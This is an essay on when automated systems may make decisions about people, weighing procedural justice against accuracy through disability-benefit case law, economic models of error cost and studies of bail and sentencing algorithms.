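# When AI may decide: procedural justice, accuracy and the cost of a wrong decision

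## The question, the argument and the proposed rule

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions about people that officials, clerks and managers used to make. Governments use it to administer welfare and to predict which defendants will reoffend, and companies use it to screen job applicants and approve loans. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, and others derive their rules from past data. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how widely it should be used. One view is that a fair procedure can matter more than a lower error rate, and that machines should therefore decide only where a wrong decision would do the person little harm.

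When an email provider's spam filter moves a message from an old friend into the junk folder, hardly anyone thinks a human should have read it first. But if a welfare agency's system stops a disabled woman's payments because her record no longer seems to meet the conditions, many people think a human should have looked at her case before the money stopped. The frequency of mistakes probably doesn't explain the difference, since the filter may well be wrong more often. One possible explanation is that a missing message is a nuisance, while missing income can make someone lose her home. Another is what a government owes the people it governs, which might include telling them the reason for a decision and listening to their reply. The two explanations usually apply to the same cases, so they are easy to confuse. The position described above draws on both.

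### Terms

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system reaches with no human judgement in the individual case. Without the words "in the individual case", no decision would count as automated, because people help build and maintain every system. Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that engineers choose the type of model, people produce and label the data it learns from, and someone has to maintain it afterwards. Huq concluded that the dispute is about timing, specifically whether a person exercises judgement after the system has classified a particular individual.

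A decision can count as automated whichever technique the system uses. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates programs that apply an agency's existing rules, programs that learn to copy past human judgements (a model that grades essays as teachers did, say), and programs that search data for whatever predicts a chosen outcome, such as repayment of a loan. A few lines of ordinary code that cut off a benefit make an automated decision just as a neural network does. *Human review* is a check of the machine's output by a person with authority to change it, before or after it takes effect. If the reviewer really weighs each case beforehand, the decision no longer counts as automated, whereas a reviewer who looks only afterwards is correcting an automated decision.

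*Statistical efficiency* means making fewer errors over many cases, or the same number at lower cost. It describes decisions as a group, so an agency can halve its error rate and still decide a particular person's case wrongly. A *wrongful refusal* denies what was due, and a *wrongful grant* gives what was not due, so two systems with the same error rate can do quite different harm. Much of the case for automation rests on statistical efficiency, and Huq's reading of the evidence supports it. He found that, on tasks both humans and machines can do, machine learning will often make fewer errors of both kinds than most human decision makers. It still makes many errors. The textbook chapter puts a typical deployed model between 0.7 and 0.8 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

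The *cost of error* is the harm done when a decision is wrong, as distinct from how often decisions are wrong. It depends partly on the person's other options. In the workshops behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people considered how severe the consequences were and whether this was someone's only chance at a decision. One German participant wanted transparency most where jail was a threat, and cared less about a rejected job application because other companies were hiring. A *substantive decision* is one that affects an important part of someone's life, such as liberty, income, health, housing or work. Substantive decisions tend to have a high cost of error, but an error in one can still do little harm, as when a benefits office miscalculates a payment by a few pence.

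*Procedural justice* is fairness in how a decision is reached, whatever the outcome. In *Procedural Justice* (2004), a theory of fairness for civil courts, Solum held that it requires notice, an opportunity to be heard, and a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. Scholars disagree about why it matters. On the *instrumental view*, a fair procedure matters only because it produces better decisions. Meyerson distinguishes two versions: economic theories weigh accuracy against its financial cost, while outcome-based theories give each person a claim to procedures suited to enforcing her legal rights. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whom Reeves quotes as a representative of this view in *Agents of Our Interests* (2025), concluded from it that an infallible God could do without procedural rights altogether.

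The *non-instrumental view* holds that institutions owe people a fair procedure even when it does not improve the decision. On this view, Alexander's infallible judge would still fail to give a person something she is owed if nobody told her the reasons for the decision or let her respond to them. Reeves holds a view of this kind, in which people with rights are active participants in settling their own claims as well as recipients of correct results.

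### The argument in premises

With these terms, the argument for restricting machines is short.

1. Institutions owe people a fair procedure in decisions that shape important parts of their lives.
2. An automated decision cannot supply a fair procedure, or cannot supply all of it.
3. The loss of a fair procedure can outweigh a gain in accuracy.
4. Therefore machines should decide only where an error costs the person little.

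The conclusion is the *cost-of-error rule*, under which AI may decide only where the consequences of an error are minor, and every other decision needs human judgement in the individual case. The rule has no recognised founder. Several writers lean towards it without stating it in quite this form.

The claim that institutions owe people a fair procedure is a moral one, so surveys can show how many people believe it but not whether it is true. Someone with an instrumental view can accept the claim because hearings catch mistakes. But if a procedure matters only because it leads to better decisions, and a machine makes even better decisions without it, that person has nothing to weigh against the machine's accuracy. The argument therefore seems to depend on the non-instrumental view, or something close to it.

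*The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* defends what may be a middle position, in which a procedure can make its outputs legitimate only if it is highly reliable, the output does not come from a predictable failure, and the failures fall fairly evenly across the population. A system with a low average error rate that predictably fails one group would not meet these conditions. They therefore give an instrumentalist a reason to reject some accurate machines, but no reason to keep a machine away from grave decisions once its engineers have fixed the pattern of mistakes.

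Many of the stories that move people in this debate do not help decide between the two views. Huq repeats one told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person checked. The case is a good argument for human review, but an instrumentalist can object to a wrong result as strongly as anyone. It does not show whether Taylor would have had a claim to a hearing if the check had been right.

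The premise that a machine cannot supply a fair procedure is partly empirical and partly moral, and it seems the least stable of the three. The textbook chapter describes a system that assessed people with illnesses for a state-provided caregiver. One field covered foot problems, and an assessor entered that a person had none because the person was an amputee. The assessor could see the person's situation, but the form had no place to record it. A better design might remove this defect.

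*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful still: AI could improve first decisions, tell a refused claimant exactly which evidence was missing, and make appeals easier to reach. It also acknowledges that opacity, spreading errors and automation bias (people's habit of deferring to a machine's output) all damage procedural justice. At least in the paper's example, the AI assists human adjudicators, so the paper counts against the premise only in part. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia provide more direct evidence in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They found in experiments that a hearing before an AI judge narrows the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine proceedings. Perceived fairness is not the same as actual fairness, but the result makes it hard to treat the premise as obvious.

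A moral question remains about what a hearing is. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, lists reasons people may have for refusing a machine's authority, among them its inability to feel empathy or to regard them as full human beings rather than collections of data points. If being heard requires a listener who understands, better forms and explanations will not provide one. But an overworked caseworker who spends four minutes on a file may not be such a listener either, and the premise holds only if human procedures, as people actually experience them, are better than the machine's.

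Weighing the lost procedure against the gain in accuracy is a moral judgement, but it depends on how much accuracy the machine adds and how much of the procedure is lost. American courts have a formula for roughly this kind of balance, which came from a dispute over disability benefits. The premise claims only that the loss *can* outweigh the gain, and almost anyone inclined to value procedure for its own sake will accept that.

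### Three forms of a right to a human decision

People who accept some version of the argument still disagree about what it entitles anyone to. *The right to human decision*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines three main proposals:

- a right to contest, under which the machine decides and the person can take the result to a human reviewer;
- a right to opt out, under which the person can have a human decide instead;
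- a right to exclude machines from particular kinds of decision altogether.

The differences are large for the woman on disability benefits. With a right to contest, she can appeal after her payments stop, but she has to understand the notice and live without the money while she waits. With a right to opt out, a caseworker handles her file from the start if she knew to ask. Under an exclusion, no system may stop her payments on its own, whether or not she has heard of the rule.

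Many governments have endorsed the general idea. The conference paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its supporters, and notes that the proposals have had little public attention. European data protection law contains at least the first of these rights. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) locates the right to contest in Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, and adds that Article 22(1) can be read more broadly as a right to object to automation as such. In the United States, the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called for a convenient way to opt out of automated systems wherever rights, opportunities or access were meaningfully at stake. Opting out was not to disadvantage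 the person in any way. Shany describes the blueprint as now abandoned.

The cost-of-error rule is the most demanding of the proposals because it excludes AI from the decisions it covers. It protects people who would never file an appeal, but it also binds those who would prefer that AI decide. Shany observes that patients, for instance, may have good reason to insist on AI systems that outperform human care. A right to contest or opt out lets each person choose whether to give up a hearing in return for speed or accuracy, while an exclusion removes that choice for everyone.

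Recent writers mostly stop short of this. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) comes close, listing high-stakes domains (credit approval, healthcare, employment, criminal justice, essential services) that institutions should not leave entirely to automated systems. But it asks that humans keep the final say *or* review, so review after the event would be enough. The paper on contestability treats exclusion as a fallback, suggesting that it may be questionable to automate a decision at all if the decision maker cannot give people enough support to contest it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to a human in the loop. He considers the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He would replace it with human involvement before, after and above the loop.

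### Two problems for the rule

As it stands, the rule does not follow from the premises. They establish that losing a fair procedure can outweigh a gain in accuracy, but the rule requires this to be true of every decision where an error has more than minor consequences. High stakes strengthen the claim to a hearing, but they also make it more valuable to avoid errors by using a more accurate machine. The stakes alone cannot show which consideration is stronger. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, treats this as a puzzle about current law, because legislators insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite what she considers significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transportation. A prompt right to contest might also restore most of the missing procedure and keep the machine's accuracy, in which case the rule could be mistaken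 even if all three premises were true. Finally, the rule assumes that nobody is owed much of a procedure where an error has minor consequences, which seems right for spam filtering but less so for a small penalty that records someone as a cheat.

The other problem is how to sort substantive decisions from trivial ones. Huq limits the decisions machines could realistically make to those that recur in high volume and leave enough data to learn from. That includes welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but excludes many trials. The included decisions are nearly all substantive, so it matters a great deal how they are sorted. Yet the harm from an error varies even among decisions of the same type. A refused loan matters little to an applicant with three other offers, but a lot to one with none. A message sent to the junk folder might be a job offer with a deadline. If legislators sort by subject,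 they will bar machines from many trivial decisions and allow them to make some serious ones. If they sort by the effect on the particular person, someone has to examine her circumstances to find out whether a machine may decide, which is much of the work the agency bought the system to avoid.

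## Disability benefits: weighing the cost of error against a hearing

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Lewis Powell (1976), writing for the Supreme Court majority, set out the formula American courts use to weigh procedure against accuracy. George Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in June 1968 because of chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better and named the doctors who had treated him. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote that it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended in May. The letter gave reasons, including that his diabetes was under control, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather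 than a strained back, and that the agency already had all the evidence it needed. The agency confirmed its conclusion, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped after July.

Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and, if that failed, had a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides appeals inside the agency. But that took more than a year, and he would have had no benefits in the meantime. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before the money stopped. The case involved no automation, but it raised the question of whether a cheap procedure, conducted on paper by people he never met, was good enough for a decision about his income.

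### Why welfare recipients got a hearing first

Eldridge relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case that welfare recipients in New York City had won in the U.S. Supreme Court. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible discussed it with her. A supervisor then sent her a letter with the reasons for ending her payments, and she had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. She could send a written statement, but she could not appear in person or question the witnesses against her. She could get a full hearing only after the payments had ended.

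The Court required the city to hold a hearing before it stopped a person's welfare payments. Welfare paid for food, housing and medical care, so a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited, and having to look for food money would make it harder to fight her case. The justices also doubted that people with little schooling could defend themselves in writing, or that a caseworker who had gathered the facts against a recipient would present her side well. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to the person deciding, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if she had one. An impartial official had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

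Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, invoked dignity as a reason for paying welfare without interruption. But he gave the hearing itself only one function, protecting people from mistaken terminations, and someone with an instrumental view of procedure could accept that. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, often to people who could never repay it. He also complained that nobody could predict the outcome of the next case from the majority's weighing of interests.

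### Three factors and several error rates

The Court decided Eldridge's case the other way, by six votes to two, with Brennan dissenting. Powell wrote that courts should weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguards would require.

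Eldridge would have received full back pay if he had won, so Powell took Eldridge's interest to be in having the income while he waited. A disabled worker probably needed it less than a welfare recipient, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on being poor. The worker might have savings, a spouse's earnings or public assistance. Powell admitted that the difference was easy to overstate. Someone too disabled to work can hardly take a temporary job, and according to government figures for 1965, the median disabled worker's family had $940 in liquid assets.

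Powell assessed the risk of error by the kind of evidence involved. Welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, while disability cases depended mostly on written reports by doctors who had examined the claimant. The claimant's representative could read the whole file, and the claimant could answer the agency's tentative reasons before its final decision. Powell concluded that an oral hearing would add little.

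The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Claimants won 58.6% of the cases they took beyond reconsideration. The reversal rate across all the agency's adverse decisions, including those nobody appealed, was 12.2%. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took two months, and without them the rate was 3.3%.

These rates differ mainly in what they divide by. For unemployment agencies, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* defines the rate as the share of cases heard that ended in the appellant's favour. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so this kind of rate overstates how often the original decisions are wrong. The 12.2% figure instead counts every unchallenged termination as correct, though some people must simply have given up. Powell added that claimants could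 submit new evidence at any stage, and that 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. A reversal might therefore mean only that the second official had more information. He considered the rates relevant but not decisive.

The relevant rate depends on who would ask for a prior hearing. Suppose that wrongly losing benefits for a year does $5,000 of harm and that a prior hearing would prevent every such mistake. If only the people who now appeal asked for one, each hearing would prevent $2,930 of harm on average. If everyone facing termination asked, and the 3.3% rate held, the average would fall to $165. Powell expected most people to ask, because they would keep their full benefits until the hearing ended.

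That expectation also affected the government's side of the balance. More hearings would cost money, as would paying ineligible people while they waited. Powell noted that this money might come from deserving claimants, because no welfare programme has unlimited funds. He held that a written procedure before benefits stopped, with a hearing available afterwards, was enough. *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the ruling in which the Social Security Administration published the decision, lists the lower hardship of a wrongful termination first among the reasons.

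Powell was describing disabled workers in general, and he thought procedural rules should fit typical cases rather than exceptions. Eldridge may have been an exception. According to Brennan's dissent, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. A court that sorts cases by type of benefit will sometimes give less protection to someone with a great deal to lose.

Together, the two decisions resemble the cost-of-error rule, since the Court demanded more procedure where a mistake would do more harm. But in both cases the argument for a hearing was that it would catch mistakes, so the justices did not have to decide what the government owes someone when the fuller procedure produces more mistakes than the alternative. Advocates of automation claim that this is now true of many decisions.

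### Error costs and process costs

Three years before *Mathews*, Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973) proposed a similar test in openly economic terms. Posner argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of two costs. Error costs are the losses to society when the legal system gets a case wrong. Direct costs are the costs of running the system, such as the time of lawyers, judges and witnesses. On this view, it is wasteful to spend a dollar on procedure to prevent 99 cents' worth of error.

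The expected cost of error is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause. Posner used this to ask whether people facing deportation or the loss of a licence should have a hearing like a trial. He multiplied the harm of a mistake by how much more often the agency would be wrong without the hearing, then compared the result with the cost of the hearing. He was more generous to the individual than this method might suggest. When the penalty is heavy and the facts are of a kind that hearings establish well, a hearing prevents a lot of expected harm, and he thought its direct cost would often be low.

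Powell's factors include much the same quantities, though he did not call for multiplying them. Posner also thought his framework would work for laws with no economic purpose, if one could, at least in principle, put a price on each failure to apply the law as intended.

### Dignity and injustice

Mashaw (1976), in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the Court for having a method for weighing interests but no theory of which interests due process exists to protect. One value he found missing was dignity. On the non-instrumental view, a person can lose dignity even when the decision is correct, and a test that considers only mistakes and money leaves out that loss.

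An economist can answer Mashaw's objection by adding dignity to the costs. This is fair in principle, but an agency can calculate what a hearing costs and nobody can calculate what dignity is worth, so in practice dignity may count for very little. The facts of *Mathews* support a better reply. Eldridge did take part in the decision, because he learned the agency's reasons and answered them before his payments stopped. He did not get an oral hearing beforehand, but that is a smaller loss than having no say at all. Powell's point about deserving claimants is also relevant, since the people whose benefits might pay for the hearings have dignity too. But Mashaw's objection requires only that Eldridge lost something, which these replies don't rule out.

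The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection, that counting only the misery a mistake causes leaves out the injustice. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981) he separated the bare harm of a wrong decision, such as lost income or months in prison, from the moral harm of suffering an injustice. An innocent prisoner and a guilty one may be equally miserable, but the state has done an injustice only to the innocent one, even if nobody ever finds out.

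Dworkin thought people were entitled to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for each person. He did not conclude that everyone has a right to the most accurate procedure money can buy. Posner's framework could in principle include such a weight, although it is hard to see how anyone would choose the number.

Moral harm in Dworkin's sense accompanies wrong decisions, so counting it makes each mistake more serious. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than officials do, his point strengthens the case for using it. Mashaw's point weakens that case, because people lose their say in every automated decision, including the correct ones.

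### When the cost-of-error rule follows

Let pH be the rate at which human officials make mistakes and pA the rate for the machine. Let C be the cost of error, including moral harm for anyone who accepts Dworkin's argument. Let S be the amount that automation saves per case, and V the value of the procedure that each person loses. A human decision then costs pH × C in expected errors, plus the officials' time. A machine's decision costs pA × C, plus a smaller running cost, plus V. Comparing the two totals, the machine should decide if

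(pH − pA)C + S > V

When V is zero, this is Posner's test applied to machines. The figures below are illustrative, and V is in dollars only for convenience.

Suppose that V is the same in every case and the machine is more accurate. A higher C then increases only the left side of the inequality, so higher stakes favour the machine. If officials err in 10% of cases and the machine in 4%, automation saves $20 per case, and the lost procedure is worth $500, the machine should decide only where an error would cost more than $8,000. People should decide the cases where an error would cost less, which is the reverse of the cost-of-error rule.

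The rule needs a ceiling on C, which can arise in two main ways. The first is that the machine might be less accurate. Suppose it errs in 6% of cases and officials in 5%, automation saves $20 per case, and V is zero. Each automated decision then adds 1% of C in expected harm, which exceeds the $20 saving once C passes $2,000. The agency should automate below that figure and use people above it. This ceiling depends only on accuracy and cost, so even someone who placed no value on procedure in itself would agree with it.

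A machine that makes fewer errors than people on average could still make more where the stakes are high. Posner observed that people usually spend more on a case when more is at stake, and that their spending makes a mistake less likely. Human error might be 10% in disputes over small sums and 2% in disputes where both sides have hired experts, while a machine that reads the same form in every case stays at 4%. The machine should then decide the small cases and people should decide the large ones. But this assumes that the parties can afford to spend more when more is at stake, and a welfare recipient does not have more to spend on her case just because she has more to lose.

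There is also a ceiling if V grows faster with C than the accuracy gain does. Suppose officials err in 10% of cases, a machine errs in 4% and saves $20, and V is 10% of C. Each dollar at stake then adds six cents to the expected benefit of greater accuracy and ten cents to the value of the procedure lost. The $20 saving covers the difference until C reaches $500.

| Cost of error (C) | Accuracy gain plus saving | Procedure lost (V) | Who should decide |
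|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 | $20 | Machine |
| $500 | $50 | $50 | Either |
| $1,000 | $80 | $100 | Human |
| $10,000 | $620 | $1,000 | Human |

Setting V at 10% of C is a strong claim. People lose V in every automated case but suffer C only when the decision is wrong, so this means that deciding about someone without hearing her is as bad as raising her risk of a wrong decision by ten percentage points. If V were 5% of C, there would be no ceiling, because the machine's six-point advantage in accuracy would outweigh the loss of V at every level of C. If V were above 10% of C, the ceiling would remain even if the machine never made a mistake, because replacing humans with a perfect machine would reduce the error rate by only ten points. Anyone who thinks that people would still need hearings before Alexander's infallible God is committed to something like this, at least for grave decisions.

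V plausibly rises with the stakes, at least up to a point. A person facing prison has a stronger claim to be heard than a person facing a parking fine. It is less clear that V keeps rising in proportion. Someone facing thirty years in prison and someone facing twenty are both owed a full hearing, and the two hearings may be worth about the same.

If V levels off as C rises, the machine should decide the cases with the highest C as well as those with the lowest. For example, if V is 10% of C up to a maximum of $2,000, the machine should decide when C is below $500 or above $33,000, and people should decide the cases in between.

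A defender of the rule can refuse to weigh a hearing against accuracy, and hold that above a certain level of harm no gain in accuracy justifies deciding without a hearing. The rule follows immediately, but the defender has assumed most of the conclusion. The defender also still has to explain why protection from wrongful decisions, which people can also claim as a right, is not equally absolute.

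Another defence of a ceiling is that a machine's mistake wrongs a person more deeply than an official's does. If officials err in 10% of cases and the machine in 4%, the machine's mistakes would have to be more than two and a half times as bad for this alone to justify a ceiling. It also matters whether the mistakes are wrongful refusals or wrongful grants. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $10,000 and a wrongful grant $1,000. Officials who err in 10% of cases, half the time by refusing and half by granting, do $550 of expected harm per case. A machine that errs in 6% of cases, always by refusing, does $600.

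### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is a counterexample to the rule as it stands. The rule would forbid it to drive because its errors can kill. But a pedestrian wants a driver to see her and stop, and if a computer does this more reliably than a person, she loses nothing by being unable to put her case to it. V is therefore close to zero. Leaving aside any saving, the decision depends on whether the computer has fewer serious accidents than a person. If it does, the high stakes are a reason to let it drive.

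The defender might answer that braking, unlike stopping a woman's benefits, is not a decision about what a person is entitled to. The agency makes that decision using facts about her life that she may know better than anyone. This answer seems right, but it changes the rule. If cars are exempt because pedestrians have no claim to be heard by them, then machines are excluded elsewhere because people do have a claim to be heard, and the cost of error matters mainly because it can make that claim stronger. By the same reasoning, a program that looks for tumours on a scan is more like the car, while a program that decides which patients get treatment is more like the benefits agency.

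### How often officials and machines are wrong

Benefit applicants have a claim to be heard, so whether AI may decide their cases depends partly on the error rates. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that agencies should compare AI with their actual officials, who get tired, forget things and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They note that the results of disability claims differ markedly from one official to another.

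Such variation can reveal error even when nobody knows the right answers. If two officials reach opposite conclusions on the same file, one of them is wrong. So if pairs of officials disagree about a fifth of files, their average error rate is at least 10%. In practice officials usually see different files, so comparing their approval rates gives only a rough idea of how often they would disagree.

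Coglianese and Lai expect a single system to treat similar claims more consistently, and they think engineers could correct its faults more easily than managers could retrain a large workforce. They also cite evidence that algorithms predict better than judges in bail cases. But if a single system misreads one kind of medical record, it will misread it for everyone, and errors that look small in one case can add up across many people. Coglianese and Lai accept that AI tools are far from perfect and can learn human biases from their data. They advise comparing AI with human decision-makers separately for each task.

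Powell's reasoning suggests which tasks to try giving to a machine first. He thought a hearing added least where the evidence consisted of standard medical reports, and a machine probably has its best chance of matching an official there. Where the decision depends on whether a claimant is telling the truth about her pain, a hearing is more useful and the machine has less evidence to use. Choosing tasks this way would sort decisions by the evidence they require, which need not match the cost of error. It would also split the disability programme, because, as Powell acknowledged, officials also have to decide whether someone of the claimant's age, education and experience could do other work.

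Error rates also change over time. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, argued that procedural requirements should change with the programmes they govern. A 1996 federal law had given agencies powerful new incentives to remove people from the welfare rolls, but many of the safeguards had barely changed since agencies adopted them after *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. Officials under pressure to cut the rolls might wrongly refuse more people than their predecessors, and a machine that learned from their decisions might repeat their errors.

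Agencies would therefore have to keep measuring. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* says that agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI to the White House budget office in its 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The article proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. An update that effectively changed the rule a system applies would require new process. Such audits could estimate pA for each version of a system, but the agency would still need an equally careful estimate of pH, which the parties in *Mathews* could not agree on.

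### How much evidence is enough

Any estimate of pA could be wrong, and this matters more when the stakes are high. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The claim that a machine makes fewer mistakes than officials is also a hypothesis, and accepting it is riskier for disability benefits than for spam.

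Suppose that officials err in 5% of cases and that a machine makes 16 mistakes in a trial of 400, or 4%. With the usual margin of error, its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. If it were 6%, the $2,000 ceiling from the earlier example would apply. A cautious agency might therefore automate small claims first. If the machine still had a 4% error rate after 10,000 cases, the range would narrow to between about 3.6% and 4.4%, and this reason for a ceiling would disappear. The trial also needs correct answers to compare the machine's decisions with, and in benefit cases these may be only the opinions of other officials.

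Rudner's argument thus supports a provisional version of the rule, which an agency could relax as it learned more. The argument also applies to officials, since an agency that keeps them is relying on a hypothesis about how often they are wrong. An agency that cared only about average harm would compare its best estimates of the error rates, 4% for the system and 5% for officials, and automate immediately. The case for waiting is stronger where one faulty system could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed, or where another trial would be cheap and might change the agency's decision.

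## Bail and sentencing: accurate prediction against the right to be heard

Bail is one of the few decisions where researchers can check whether the person deciding was right. Soon after an arrest, a judge chooses whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. If the defendant goes home, records later show whether she came back to court and whether the police arrested her again. Researchers can compare a prediction about her with those records, whereas an agency has to ask another official to find out how often its disability decisions are wrong. Mistakes about bail are also serious. A defendant who would have returned may lose her job while in jail, and one whom the judge should have detained may hurt somebody.

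### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues used records of bail decisions in New York City to ask whether a computer model would have chosen better than the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, explain that such comparisons are hard because a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have correctly predicted the risk but had another reason, such as punishment. Bail suited the study because the law required these judges to consider only how the defendant might misbehave after release.

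A bigger problem was that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could not assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge might have seen something the record omits, such as a gang tattoo.

The researchers relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of 100 should be much alike. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the 20 the model ranks as riskiest as jailed, leaving 70 released, the same number as under the strict judge. The lenient judge actually released all 70, so the researchers can count how many missed court and compare that number with the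 strict judge's. This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the team ran simulations under different assumptions about what the judges might have noticed.

The judges were poor at identifying the riskiest defendants. They released people the model rated at 75% risk almost as often as those it rated at 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people, but the additional people came from across the whole range of predicted risk. In the simulations, using the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not mean that assaults would fall by a quarter.

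The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. They were also inconsistent, and even a model trained only to imitate their decisions did better at reducing crime than they did.

If these estimates are right, the accuracy side of the inequality in the previous section is large for bail, because the model has a substantial advantage and errors do serious harm. Rambachan (2024) later analysed the same records in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, assuming less about what the judges wanted, and reached more cautious conclusions. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, and that a model would clearly improve on their decisions in the cases where they made those mistakes. Whether it should replace all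 the judges' decisions depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

The results also depend on the model. Most tools that courts use are simple scoring systems, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The widely used Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than judges' decisions, and that it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

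### When judges received the scores

The model made the decisions in the New York simulations, but in real courts a judge receives the tool's advice and can ignore it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial of this arrangement, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongful detention and wrongful release did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided alone. This is not very surprising if the tool was less accurate than the judges.

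Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a sentencing tool in Virginia meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher. But judges often departed from its advice, and its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while black offenders got longer sentences.

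Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that a minority of the 62 judges in their sample did better than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address predicted little. Only some judges could identify the useful information outside the algorithm's data.

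Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges defer to them blindly. Insisting that judges keep the final say may therefore mean losing much of the gain in the New York simulations, though nobody has yet tested that kind of model in a courtroom.

### State v. Loomis

Even so, American courts have begun to insist on a human decision-maker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge from a man whose sentencing judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep consulting such scores, but it held that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also held that, as a matter of due process, a score "may not be considered as the determinative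 factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community (quoted in Huq).

This prevents a machine from choosing between prison and probation by itself. The ruling is less clear about how much influence a score may have. Suppose a judge has read everything else in the file and is evenly divided about whether an offender can live safely in the community, and a high score persuades her that he can't. The score has then decided the outcome, although she considered many other things. If the ruling forbids this, a score can never change her answer and there is little point in showing it to her. But allowing it means that a score can in practice determine whether someone goes to prison, which the court said it must not do.

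Huq questions whether adding a judge to an algorithm improves its decisions. The federal sentencing guidelines used to work like a simple algorithm. After the U.S. Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. The New York and Virginia findings mostly fit this pattern, though the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' sample are an exception. A general rule that a judge must decide therefore needs some justification besides accuracy.

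### A chance to speak

The simplest such justification is that a person facing jail should be able to speak before the decision, even if nothing she says will change it. Huq found little support for this interest in American law. The best candidate was a defendant's constitutional right to represent herself, which she keeps even if a lawyer would serve her better. But most defendants use the same provision to choose a lawyer, and judges hold those who defend themselves to strict formal rules. Huq inferred that the law protects a defendant's choice of representative rather than her taking part personally.

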